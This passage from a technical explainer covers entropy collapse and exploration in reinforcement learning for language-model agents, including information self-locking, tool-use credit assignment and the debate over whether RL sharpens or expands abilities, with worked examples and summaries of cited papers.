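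To see how training changes this number, take the simple softmax policy from earlier, with a score $z_a$ for each action. A small change $\Delta z_a$ in the scores changes each probability by

$$\Delta\pi(a)\approx\pi(a)\big(\Delta z_a-\overline{\Delta z}\big)$$

where $\overline{\Delta z}$ is the average change, weighted by the policy's own probabilities. The entropy then changes by $-\sum_a\Delta\pi(a)(\log\pi(a)+1)$. The 1 drops out, because the changes in probability add up to zero. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

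$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big)$$

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, apply this result to two training rules. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, and it moves each score by the step size $\eta$ times the action's advantage. The plain policy gradient also multiplies by the action's probability. Therefore

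$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}(\log\pi,\,A)\quad\text{(natural)},\qquad \Delta H\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}(\log\pi,\,\pi A)\quad\text{(plain)}$$

With the natural gradient, entropy falls when the agent's more probable actions tend to have higher advantages, and rises when its less probable actions do. The table applies both formulas to the coding agent.

| | Answer immediately | Read the documentation | Run the program | Entropy change, natural | Entropy change, plain |
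|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Success rates if the favourite is best | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125η | −0.039η |
| Success rates if the rarest action is best | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.060η | +0.013η |

When answering immediately is best, the average success rate is 0.78, so the advantages are +0.12, −0.28 and −0.28. When running the program is best, the average is 0.54 and the advantages are −0.04, −0.04 and +0.36. The plain gradient changes the scores in the same directions, but it shrinks the increase more than the decrease because it changes a rare action's score slowly.

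The increase doesn't last. If the agent keeps training with the natural gradient and running the program stays best, its entropy peaks at about 0.99, when it runs the program in 37 per cent of attempts. After that, running the program becomes its most common choice and entropy falls towards zero. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a finite problem of this kind always has an optimal policy with no randomness. Low entropy at the end of training is therefore not a fault in itself, but it is a problem if the agent stops varying its actions before it has found out which one is best.

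*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a variant of the formula for a single sampled action, in this case a token. The sign of the effect depends on whether the token's probability is above or below $e^{-H}$, which is about 0.45 in the coding example. Rewarding an immediate answer in that example lowers entropy, and rewarding either of the other two starts raises it. Penalties have the opposite effects, so penalizing a clumsy first attempt to run the program narrows the policy.

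Language models mostly sample tokens that they already give high probability, so rewards mostly strengthen existing habits. Hao and colleagues tested this and found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained on only the correct attempts but stayed high when they trained on only the incorrect ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is also fairly well calibrated at the start of training. It tends to be right where it is confident, which makes the covariance between confidence and correctness positive. Petrenko and colleagues add that strictly on-policy training doesn't prevent this narrowing, although repeated updates on the same batch make it stronger.

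### How a rare strategy disappears by chance

The covariance formula uses exact averages, but as we saw, a finite batch can miss a rare action and so give no direct evidence for it. Suppose that in one attempt per thousand, the coding agent starts by running an older version of the program to find out when the dates first went wrong. Even if this always works, a batch of 500 attempts contains no example of it with probability

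$$0.999^{500}\approx 0.61$$

An agent may lose a good strategy without trying it, unlike the agent in the previous section, which abandoned a good option after trying it and having bad luck.

The strategy's share can also shrink when it is missing from a batch, because training changes the scores of the other strategies. For example, if answering immediately succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a plain-gradient step with $\eta=1$ reduces the missing strategy's share by about 4.5 per cent of its current value. If the share falls to one in 10,000, about 95 per cent of batches of this size will not include it.

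A neural network's choices are linked, as we saw, so training on one attempt also changes the probability of others. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which analyses the training of agents, gives the rate of change for response $y_i$ in a group of $G$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_i\mid x)=\eta\sum_{j=1}^{G}A_j\,\langle g_i,g_j\rangle$$

Here $g_i$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $i$ more probable. The product $\langle g_i,g_j\rangle$ is large when a change that favours one response also favours the other. A strategy missing from the batch can therefore gain probability if it is similar enough to attempts that succeeded, or lose probability if it resembles attempts that failed. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* derives conditions under which the failures in a group reduce the probability of every attempt in it, including the successes. The lost probability goes to responses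 outside the group, which may be better or nonsensical.

GRPO adds another obstacle. A group with eight passes gives no reward signal, just like the group with eight failures described earlier. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, all eight get the same score with probability

$$p^8+(1-p)^8$$

Less than 1 per cent of groups give no signal when the agent succeeds half the time, but this rises to 92 per cent when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Very low success rates are just as bad as very high ones.

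Low entropy makes groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails more common, even if the agent's average performance stays the same. Compare two agents that each pass the tests in half of all attempts. One passes each task half the time, so nearly every group contains both passes and failures. The other always makes the same attempt at a given task, so it always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, and none of its groups gives a reward signal. This second agent cannot learn from reward on the tasks it fails, however many attempts it makes, unless something else makes its attempts vary again.

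### What happens in real training runs

The broadest evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who trained 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and then drifted towards zero. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, both figures were above 93 per cent.

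They also found that a simple curve relates the two quantities. If $R$ is the score on held-out problems, then

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy the score reaches a ceiling of $b-a$. Using only the first 36 training steps of models in the Qwen2.5 family, Cui and colleagues predicted scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

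They interpret the curve as a trade of entropy for performance. The fit alone cannot establish this. Both quantities change quickly at first and slowly later, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither caused the other. Their runs also used no penalty or bonus to keep entropy up, and they acknowledge that other models and off-policy data have produced different patterns.

A more direct test is to stop entropy from falling and see whether performance still improves. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with about 17,000 training problems. The training objective included an entropy bonus that applied only while entropy was below its original level. After an early dip, entropy returned to about where it had started. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a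 mathematics competition for US high-school students, kept rising and went above that of the ordinary run, so the model did not have to lose entropy to improve.

Jin and colleagues also measured how entropy correlated with performance on seven benchmarks. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and range from −1 to 1. "Average score" is the success rate over 64 attempts, and "any success" counts a problem as solved if at least one of those attempts succeeds.

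| Benchmark | Entropy and average score | Entropy and any success |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

For most of the benchmarks, entropy is a poor predictor of the average score. On the five mathematics benchmarks, it is more consistently related to the chance of at least one success, which makes sense because varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. The strong negative correlation for coding is hard to interpret, because the model trained only on mathematics and anything that improved steadily while entropy fell would show a negative correlation.

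When a model loses entropy may matter more than how much it has at the end. Petrenko and colleagues found that test accuracy was related to the total entropy a model had maintained in training so far. Runs that lost entropy early did worse, while entropy differences limited to the last few steps hardly mattered. This fits the idea that variety helps an agent collect data and becomes less necessary once the agent has learned from that data.

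The covariance formula explains the general direction of training well, but it is a poor guide to which tokens cause the change in entropy. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues treated each whole response as one action and found that the covariance stayed positive and that its curve closely resembled the actual fall in entropy. Hao and colleagues compared the same kind of estimate with entropy changes at individual tokens in three models and found correlations of roughly 0 to 0.05. Their own formula, which includes clipping and the entropy at each token, reached about 0.4.

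### Keeping entropy up

One widely used remedy changes the clipping rule, which limits how far PPO and GRPO can move an action's probability in one batch. The usual margin is 20 per cent either way, so an action with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the update stops, while one with probability 0.7 can rise to 0.84. The rule therefore restricts increases in the probability of rare actions, which would make the agent more varied. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper margin to 28 per cent and keeps the lower one at 20 per cent. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, this made entropy rise instead of collapse. Widening the lower margin to 28 per cent made the collapse worse, because it let training reduce the probability of rare tokens further.

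Small numerical errors can shift these margins. Petrenko and colleagues examined training software that rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a compact number format. Near −5, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.03 apart. The software calculates the ratio by taking the exponential of the difference between two rounded values. Because the exponential curves upwards, errors that average zero still raise the ratio on average. The measured ratio therefore reaches the upper margin too early and the lower margin too late, which favours falling entropy. Petrenko and colleagues fixed only numerical problems and reached 79 per cent on the normal test set of AppWorld, where agents complete tasks in simulated apps, and 71 per cent on its harder set. Some of the narrowing that developers attribute to reinforcement learning may therefore come from their software.

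Cui and colleagues instead act on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method ignores the updates for a small random selection of these tokens, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest values. They report their scores in *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open-source training framework verl. KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Raising the upper clipping margin gave 38.8 and 47.2. The larger model improved mostly on the harder tests. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 21.8 to 36.8, while its MATH-500 score barely changed. These are the developers' own results, without error ranges, and an AIME set contains only 30 problems.

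Other methods reweight attempts or tokens. Jin and colleagues reduce the weight of tokens with positive advantages. Hao and colleagues estimate each token's effect on entropy and reduce the weight of those with very large effects. They also warn against simply giving larger advantages to tokens where the model is uncertain, because this amplifies entropy changes in both directions and can speed up a collapse that has already begun. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) addresses part of this problem by making the weighting depend on the result. Uncertain decisions get more of the credit when an attempt succeeds, and confident ones get more of the blame when it fails.

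Even rewards unrelated to correctness can raise entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) simulates GRPO without clipping, using such rewards to train a policy with two actions. In the simulation, entropy grew only when the policy strongly preferred one action at the start. Random changes can weaken a strong preference, but they provide no information about which alternative is worth trying.

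Entropy can also be too high, as in a model that chooses its words almost at random. Jin and colleagues note that a fixed entropy bonus is hard to set, because a small one does nothing and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few graphics processors, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 of one run. In later versions entropy rose too far instead, and raising the upper clipping margin was not enough by itself to fix this. A version with Clip-Cov stabilized after some oscillation. This is one person's report on one agent, but few other accounts include the failed runs.

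### Varied words, identical reasoning

High entropy doesn't guarantee that an agent is considering different strategies. A language model's entropy is usually an average over tokens, so it includes variety in wording. The coding agent could say in a hundred ways that it will look for the error and fix it, without ever mentioning dates.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They study agents that act over several turns and write out some reasoning before each action. Let $X$ be the input and $Z$ the reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

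$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

Entropy monitoring approximates the conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$, which measures the variety among attempts at the same task. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the task. Suppose there are 64 equally likely tasks, and the agent picks at random from 1,000 standard phrases regardless of the task. Then $H(Z\mid X)$ is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, but $I(X;Z)$ is zero. If each task had its own set of phrases, the mutual information would be $\log 64$, or about 4.2.

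To detect the problem, Wang and colleagues compute how probable a piece of reasoning is under the model, given each input in the batch. If the reasoning responds to its own input, that input should usually give it the highest probability. If an agent has completely collapsed into templates, the test would match only 1.56 per cent of its reasoning to the right input in a batch of 64, which is chance. The test needs no other model. Across their experiments, one version of the mutual information measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, so it is only moderately informative. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, meaning that higher entropy went with slightly worse performance.

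Their explanation starts from the groups that give little or no reward signal. Training objectives often include an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving away from the original model, and these still change the parameters when the rewards do not. If $g_{\text{task}}$ is the part of the update that comes from reward, its size is limited by how much the rewards for input $x$ vary:

$$|g_{\text{task}}(x)|\le C\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid X=x)}$$

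Wang and colleagues sorted inputs into six groups by this variance. The part of the update that came from rewards grew with the variance, while the part from the bonus and penalty stayed about the same, so the bonus and penalty dominate on inputs with almost no variance. Since they apply equally to every input, they can gradually remove what was specific to each one. An entropy bonus that developers add to prevent narrowing may then keep the wording varied while the reasoning becomes generic.

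Their remedy is to update only on the inputs whose rewards vary most. They report that this improved both input dependence and performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution. However, it also reduces coverage. A task that the agent passes once in eight attempts has less than half the reward variance of one that it passes four times, so the filter ranks it lower, even though that single pass may contain a strategy the agent has hardly ever tried.

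### Does training add abilities or only sharpen them?

If training mainly raises the probability of what already works, a trained model might be more reliable than the original without being able to solve anything new. Researchers call this sharpening. They usually test for it with pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a single problem with success rate $p$, the expected value is

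$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the original model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45 per cent on average and the original 6 per cent. With 14 or more attempts per problem, the original model scores higher. With 256, it solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model solves only one.

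*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, increased. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily declined.

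In mathematics, the checker looks only at the final answer, so some successes that came only after many attempts could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are less likely to explain the coding results, because it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

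They also tried to find the cause. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and making 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 helped only slightly. When they made the trained model's output more random, so that its entropy matched the original model's, it improved a little but still did worse than the original. This suggests that the two models differ in which solutions they produce most often, as well as in how much their outputs vary. Adding randomness spreads probability over many alternatives, but it cannot specifically restore a method that training has made very unlikely.

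Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned quite high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, often higher than to its own typical responses. This supports the view that training selected from solutions the original model could already produce, although the test used only two problems, with 16 responses from each model. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger one, meaning it was trained on the stronger model's reasoning, scored higher than its original version at every $k$ they tested. Its training data included solutions that the original version would rarely or never have produced.

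*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned order of tasks. A simple calculation shows how this might work. Suppose a problem requires three steps, and the original model gets each one right with probability 0.01. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If it first trains on easier problems that each need only one of the steps, and its success rate on each step rises to 80 per cent, it will solve the full problem about half the time. Training has only strengthened steps the model could already take, but the model can now combine them to solve a problem it was very unlikely to solve before in any realistic number of attempts.

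Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues accept that with enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, so their claim has to be about what a model can solve in a practical number of attempts. By that standard, the three-step example is a new ability. Someone who asks only whether training introduced a step that the original model never took would call it sharpening. In a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", Verma (2026) argues for sharpening, drawing on training runs done on a small budget.

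Cui and colleagues take a position between the two. They agree that a model's performance is capped once its entropy runs out, but they attribute the cap to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. If they are right, longer training should help only when developers also preserve variety. Some evidence supports this. The entropy-controlled run by Jin and colleagues kept improving after the ordinary one had levelled off, and Petrenko and colleagues report that models trained to preserve entropy remained better able to learn in new environments. Neither result shows that a model gained abilities its original version lacked. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the original.

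Their negative result is strongest for the kind of training they studied, in which models of up to 32 billion parameters answered self-contained problems in a single response. They suggest that an agent may need to interact with an environment over several turns to gain new experience. When the coding agent runs a program, the output can contain a fact that wasn't in its original training data, and the agent can learn from that fact even if its policy only sharpens. But this helps only as long as the agent keeps running programs.

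## Can training teach an agent to stop seeking information?

Training can make an agent ask fewer useful questions, search less or stop running programs, and its reward may rise while this happens. Training can also make an agent search far more than it needs to. The outcome depends largely on whether attempts that include a search currently score better than attempts that don't, which depends on how well the agent uses what it finds.

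Unlike most other actions, questions, searches and program runs help an agent only if it uses what it learns from them. An edit that fixes the date parser makes the tests pass regardless, but running the program on one of the troublesome files helps only if the agent reads the output and then writes a different correction. These actions also determine what else the agent can learn. If the coding agent stops running programs, it loses practice at everything that starts from program output, whereas if it stops making one kind of edit, it loses practice only at that edit.

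### A good question that earns no credit

Suppose a user's files write dates either day first or month first, with equal probability, and the coding agent asks one question before it writes a correction. The good question is which order the files use. A useless one is how many files there are. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent asks the good question, and $u$ the probability that it then uses the answer. If it uses the answer, it passes the tests. Otherwise it guesses and passes half the time. Its success rate is

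$$J=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,qu,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=\tfrac12 u,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u}=\tfrac12 q$$

The gain from asking better questions is proportional to how often the agent uses the answers. If it never uses them ($u=0$), the good question leads to exactly as many passes as the useless one, so it has no advantage. The gain from using answers is likewise proportional to how often the agent asks.

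Small values are almost as bad. With $q=u=0.05$, a batch of 1,000 attempts contains about 50 good questions, and the agent uses two or three of the answers. This adds 1.25 passes on average, but the number of passes in those 50 attempts varies by about 3.5 by chance. If the agent used 90 per cent of the answers, the same 50 questions would add 22.5 passes.

A small disadvantage to asking turns this standstill into a decline. Suppose asking takes time and so lowers the success rate by 0.05 compared with answering at once. Asking the good question then helps only if $u$ is above 0.1. An agent that uses 5 per cent of the answers does slightly worse when it asks, so training makes it ask less, and it gets fewer answers to practise on.

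### Information self-locking

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, study this trap in tasks where the agent must ask for information it lacks. They split the agent's behaviour into action selection, which determines what it asks, and belief tracking, which determines how it changes its view after a reply. For analysis, they represent the agent's view at step $t$ as a belief $b_t$, which gives a probability to each possible answer, though the language model need not store these probabilities. They measure a belief's quality by the probability it gives to the true answer, $\Psi(b)=b(s^\star)$.

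Each ability gets its own index:

$$I_{\mathrm{AS}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(\bar b_H)-\Psi(\bar b_0)\big],\qquad C_{\mathrm{BT}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\max\big(\Psi(b_{t+1})-\Psi(b_t),\,0\big)\Big]$$

The bars in the first formula mean that an ideal Bayesian reasoner interprets the replies, so $I_{\mathrm{AS}}$ measures how informative the agent's way of asking is. The second index, $C_{\mathrm{BT}}$, adds up all the increases in the agent's own belief in the truth. In the date example, a good question raises the ideal reasoner's belief in the truth from one half to one, so $I_{\mathrm{AS}}=q/2$. If the agent's belief doesn't move when it ignores a reply, $C_{\mathrm{BT}}=qu/2$. The second index therefore depends on whether the agent asks as well as on how skillfully it uses answers, because an agent that would use every answer perfectly but never asks also scores zero.

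The self-locking regime is the set of agents for which both indices are below small thresholds, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. Theorem 3.4 limits how much one training step of size $\eta$ can improve an agent in this regime:

$$\Delta^+ I_{\mathrm{AS}}\le \eta\,\alpha\,C_{\mathrm{BT}}+o(\eta),\qquad \Delta^+ C_{\mathrm{BT}}\le \eta\,(\beta_I I_{\mathrm{AS}}+\beta_C C_{\mathrm{BT}})+o(\eta)$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are positive constants that depend on the problem, and $o(\eta)$ is a remainder that is negligible for small steps. The first inequality has no term for $I_{\mathrm{AS}}$, so an agent that hardly uses the answers it gets can make little progress in asking better questions. Belief tracking can improve a little on its own, because the agent may learn to use the evidence it already gets better.

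The theorem limits only improvement, so either index could still fall or fluctuate. It also doesn't make the trap permanent. Ignoring a small correction, the agent must stay in the regime for at least

$$\frac{1}{\eta m}\log\frac{\varepsilon}{I_0}$$

steps, where $m$ is the larger of $\alpha$ and $\beta_I+\beta_C$, and $I_0$ is the starting value of $I_{\mathrm{AS}}$. The proof takes $C_{\mathrm{BT}}$ to start no higher than this. If $\eta m$ were 0.01 and $I_0$ a tenth of $\varepsilon$, the minimum would be about 230 steps. Starting at a hundredth of $\varepsilon$ would only double it. Zou and colleagues give no values of the constants for a real model, but their PPO runs lasted 200 steps, so a slow escape could look like none.

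Some of the assumptions are mild, such as bounded gradients and an expected reward that never falls as the final belief improves. Others are stronger. One is that no single reply can raise the agent's belief by more than a constant times $C_{\mathrm{BT}}$. This fits an agent that handles all replies badly, but not one that would understand a very clear reply but rarely asks for it. If the agent runs a program once in 1,000 attempts, and the output always raises its belief by 0.5, $C_{\mathrm{BT}}$ may be only 0.0005. The constant would then have to be at least 1,000, making the limit too loose to be of much use. Another assumption is that harmful changes of belief are equally likely after every action, which excludes cases where program output is especially likely to confuse the agent.

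The analysis also updates the two abilities separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for both. Training the agent to interpret replies could therefore improve or worsen its questions, an effect the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why the learning signal is weak, which the experiments test.

### Rising reward without better questions

In the preference task, the agent must work out how much a user values each of several film attributes. It chooses two films and a few attributes, and the user says which film is better on those attributes alone. A question is informative only if each film scores higher on at least one of the chosen attributes, because otherwise the agent could have predicted the reply. In the medical task, MediQ, the agent reads a short case description, questions a patient simulated by another language model, and chooses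 among four answers. Zou and colleagues count the new clinical facts that each question brings out.

When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with reward only for the final result, the reward rose in both tasks. The model's belief tracking improved slightly, but its questions stayed about as informative as before or became less so.

One experiment tested whether poor belief tracking was hiding the value of good questions. It kept the agent's questions fixed but passed the replies to a better reasoner, either a hand-written rule or a stronger language model. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with reward. The agent had been asking some useful questions, but it used the replies too poorly for the reward to reflect this.

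A further test on MediQ replaced every patient reply with "Unknown". This reduced the score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training, but only from 61.00 to 55.50 after training. A measure of how far the agent kept to its first judgment rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

The ordinary score rose by 19.75 points, while the score with no information from the patient rose by 25 points. The agent had become better at choosing an answer from the opening description, which increases a reward for the final answer just as better questioning would.

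Part of the change may be harmless, because an agent that reads the description well needs replies less. Before training, the replies recovered 10.75 of the 69.5 points that the agent missed without them, or 15 per cent. After training, they recovered 5.5 of 44.5, or 12 per cent, so by this measure they lost only a little of their value. The next experiments give stronger evidence of a fault, because they show that the agent could have learned to ask much better questions.

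### Giving credit to the question itself

The remedy that Zou and colleagues propose, AREW (short for advantage reweighting), adds a rough judgment of each step to the usual advantages. It works as follows:

1. After each question, a simple rule assigns +1 if the reply was informative, −1 if it was not or the question was a repeat, and in some tasks 0 for no judgment.
2. After each change of belief, a second rule compares the agent's stated confidence before and after the reply. In most of the tasks it assigns +1 if an informative reply brought the agent closer to the truth.
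3. Within each rollout, every positive step gets a weight $u_t=1/P$ and every negative step gets $u_t=-1/N$, where $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of positive and negative steps. The weights add up to zero. If either kind is missing, they are all zero.
4. Training uses $A_t+\lambda u_t$ in place of the advantage $A_t$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the coding agent fails a task after asking two informative and three useless questions, and every step has an advantage of −0.58. With $\lambda=0.5$, the correction changes the advantage to −0.33 for each informative question and −0.75 for each useless one. Training still discourages both kinds, but the informative ones less. A larger $\lambda$ could make the advantage of the informative questions positive, but very strong corrections made training unstable in the experiments.

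The table gives average test results for ordinary PPO and for AREW with both kinds of judgment.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | Qwen2.5-7B, AREW | Llama-3.1-8B, PPO | Llama-3.1-8B, AREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2 attributes per question | 24.00 | 49.33 | 27.33 | 54.67 |
| Preferences, 3 attributes per question | 18.33 | 80.33 | 11.00 | 77.67 |
| Preferences, all 8 attributes | 30.52 | 47.89 | 55.21 | 61.28 |
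| Preferences, all 6 attributes | 32.03 | 44.47 | 6.00 | 54.65 |
| Medical questions (MediQ) | 50.50 | 61.25 | 63.50 | 70.75 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.33 | 41.00 | 24.33 | 44.33 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.33 | 42.33 | 31.00 | 49.00 |

The gains of 60 points or more come from one preference task. With Qwen, about 5 per cent of the questions in that task were informative after ordinary training, compared with 83 per cent under AREW. AREW trains on the same definition of "informative" that this measure uses, so some of the improvement is to be expected. When GPT-5 graded the questions against a separate set of criteria, ordinary training scored 0.18 and AREW scored 0.67. In the medical task, PPO's 50.50 is well below the 61.00 in the "Unknown" test, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

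Two of the nine tasks are versions of a telephone-support benchmark. In one, the agent can fix a fault with its own tools or tell a simulated customer what to do. Under ordinary PPO, the agent gradually relied more on the customer and less on its own tools, so it continued to have difficulty with faults that only it could repair. After 70 steps, its average reward was 0.20, compared with 0.50 under AREW.

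AREW needs judgments that are right more often than wrong, after weighting each step by its influence on the update. Zou and colleagues tested this by reversing a random share of them:

| Judgments reversed | Preferences, 3 attributes | Troubleshooting, hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |
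| Ordinary PPO | 18.3 | 21.3 |

They describe the method as robust because it stays above ordinary PPO throughout. That seems generous for the preference task, where one wrong judgment in ten halved the score. The higher score with 20 per cent of judgments wrong suggests that results also vary a good deal between runs. At 50 per cent, the judgments contain no information, so they are unlikely to explain the 12-point lead over PPO.

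Adding the same judgments directly to the reward worked less well. With 20 per cent of the judgments reversed, this method scored 32.3 on the preference task, against 65.0 for AREW. An agent rewarded for each apparently good question can increase its total reward by asking more of them, whereas under AREW the positive weights always add up to one.

For coding, the rule would be hard to write. A patient who replies "Unknown" has clearly revealed nothing, but a program nearly always prints something, whether or not the output is informative. The second judgment also requires the correct answer during training, and a test suite doesn't provide a probability for each possible cause of a bug.

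### Blame for the tools in failed attempts

Ordinary training can turn against tools even when the agent uses their output well. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a version of GRPO for agents that work over several turns, in which a turn is one stretch of the agent's own output. As in ordinary GRPO, all tokens in an attempt share one advantage, but here the group average counts each attempt once per turn. Adding up the credit for all tokens that form tool calls gives

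$$C_{\text{tool}}=\frac{M\sigma}{N}\big(\bar m^{+}-\bar m^{-}\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards across turns, and $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in successful and failed attempts. The total is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more of these tokens per turn.

Suppose six of eight attempts at the date problem pass after two turns each, with 20 tool-call tokens per turn. The other two fail after five turns each, with 40 tool-call tokens per turn, because the agent kept correcting a command that would not run. The advantages are about +0.91 for the passing attempts and −1.10 for the failing ones. The 240 tool-call tokens in the passing attempts contribute +219, and the 400 in the failing attempts contribute −438. The total is negative even though three quarters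 of the attempts passed.

This kind of imbalance is common because agents tend to retry failed tool calls. A successful retry still gets a negative advantage if the agent later makes an unrelated mistake. Many training programs also average over tokens, which gives long attempts more weight than short ones. In the experiments, this weighting turned the total credit for tools from positive to negative in 73.6 per cent of batches.

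The total doesn't directly predict how often the agent will call tools. In a run with Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, the rate of tool use stayed roughly the same while a falling share of the calls ran successfully. Accuracy first rose and then dropped below that of a reference without tools, a problem that counting calls would not have revealed.

The proposed correction adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool-call token in a group, just enough to raise a negative average to zero. It also compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools, and retrains the agent on stored calls from earlier successes. On six reasoning benchmarks, the combined method raised average accuracy by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. The stored calls matter most for the data-gathering loop because they still provide examples of tool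 use after the agent has stopped using tools, when comparing attempts with and without them is no longer possible.

### Why some agents search less and others more

*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes an agent that abruptly stopped searching while being trained with rewards for correct final answers. At training step 300, it searched in 99.5 per cent of its runs on 1,000 test questions. By step 400, it searched in none of them. Accuracy fell from 26.0 to 21.8 per cent, and then to 19.2 per cent at step 500.

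The share of runs that ended with an answer rose from 49.9 to 99.3 per cent between steps 300 and 400. If unfinished runs count as wrong, the agent was right in about 52 per cent of the runs it finished when it searched, and about 22 per cent when it didn't. Training may have favoured giving up search because almost every run then finished, but overall accuracy fell, so this is probably not the whole explanation. *MultiAgent-OPD* does not isolate the cause.

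Other agents search more as training proceeds. In *IterSynth* (2026), the average number of search rounds rose from about 4 to about 12 in the first 45 steps, and accuracy on new questions eventually rose from 33 to 44 per cent. In *MTA-Agent* (2026), the share of attempts that used web search rose from 72 to 99 per cent. The trend can also reverse within a run. In *SciLENS* (2026), the research agent's tool calls per task started at about 48, fell for a while, and then rose to a peak of nearly 58.

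These results fit the date example. Reward makes searching more common when attempts with a search do better than attempts at the same task without one. That is likely when the agent can't answer from memory, can use what it finds and has enough time to finish. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six agents on 830 hard questions. On questions where only some agents found the key evidence, the agents that found it answered correctly 73.8 per cent of the time and the others 2.2 per cent. On such tasks, an agent that stops searching loses nearly all its reward.

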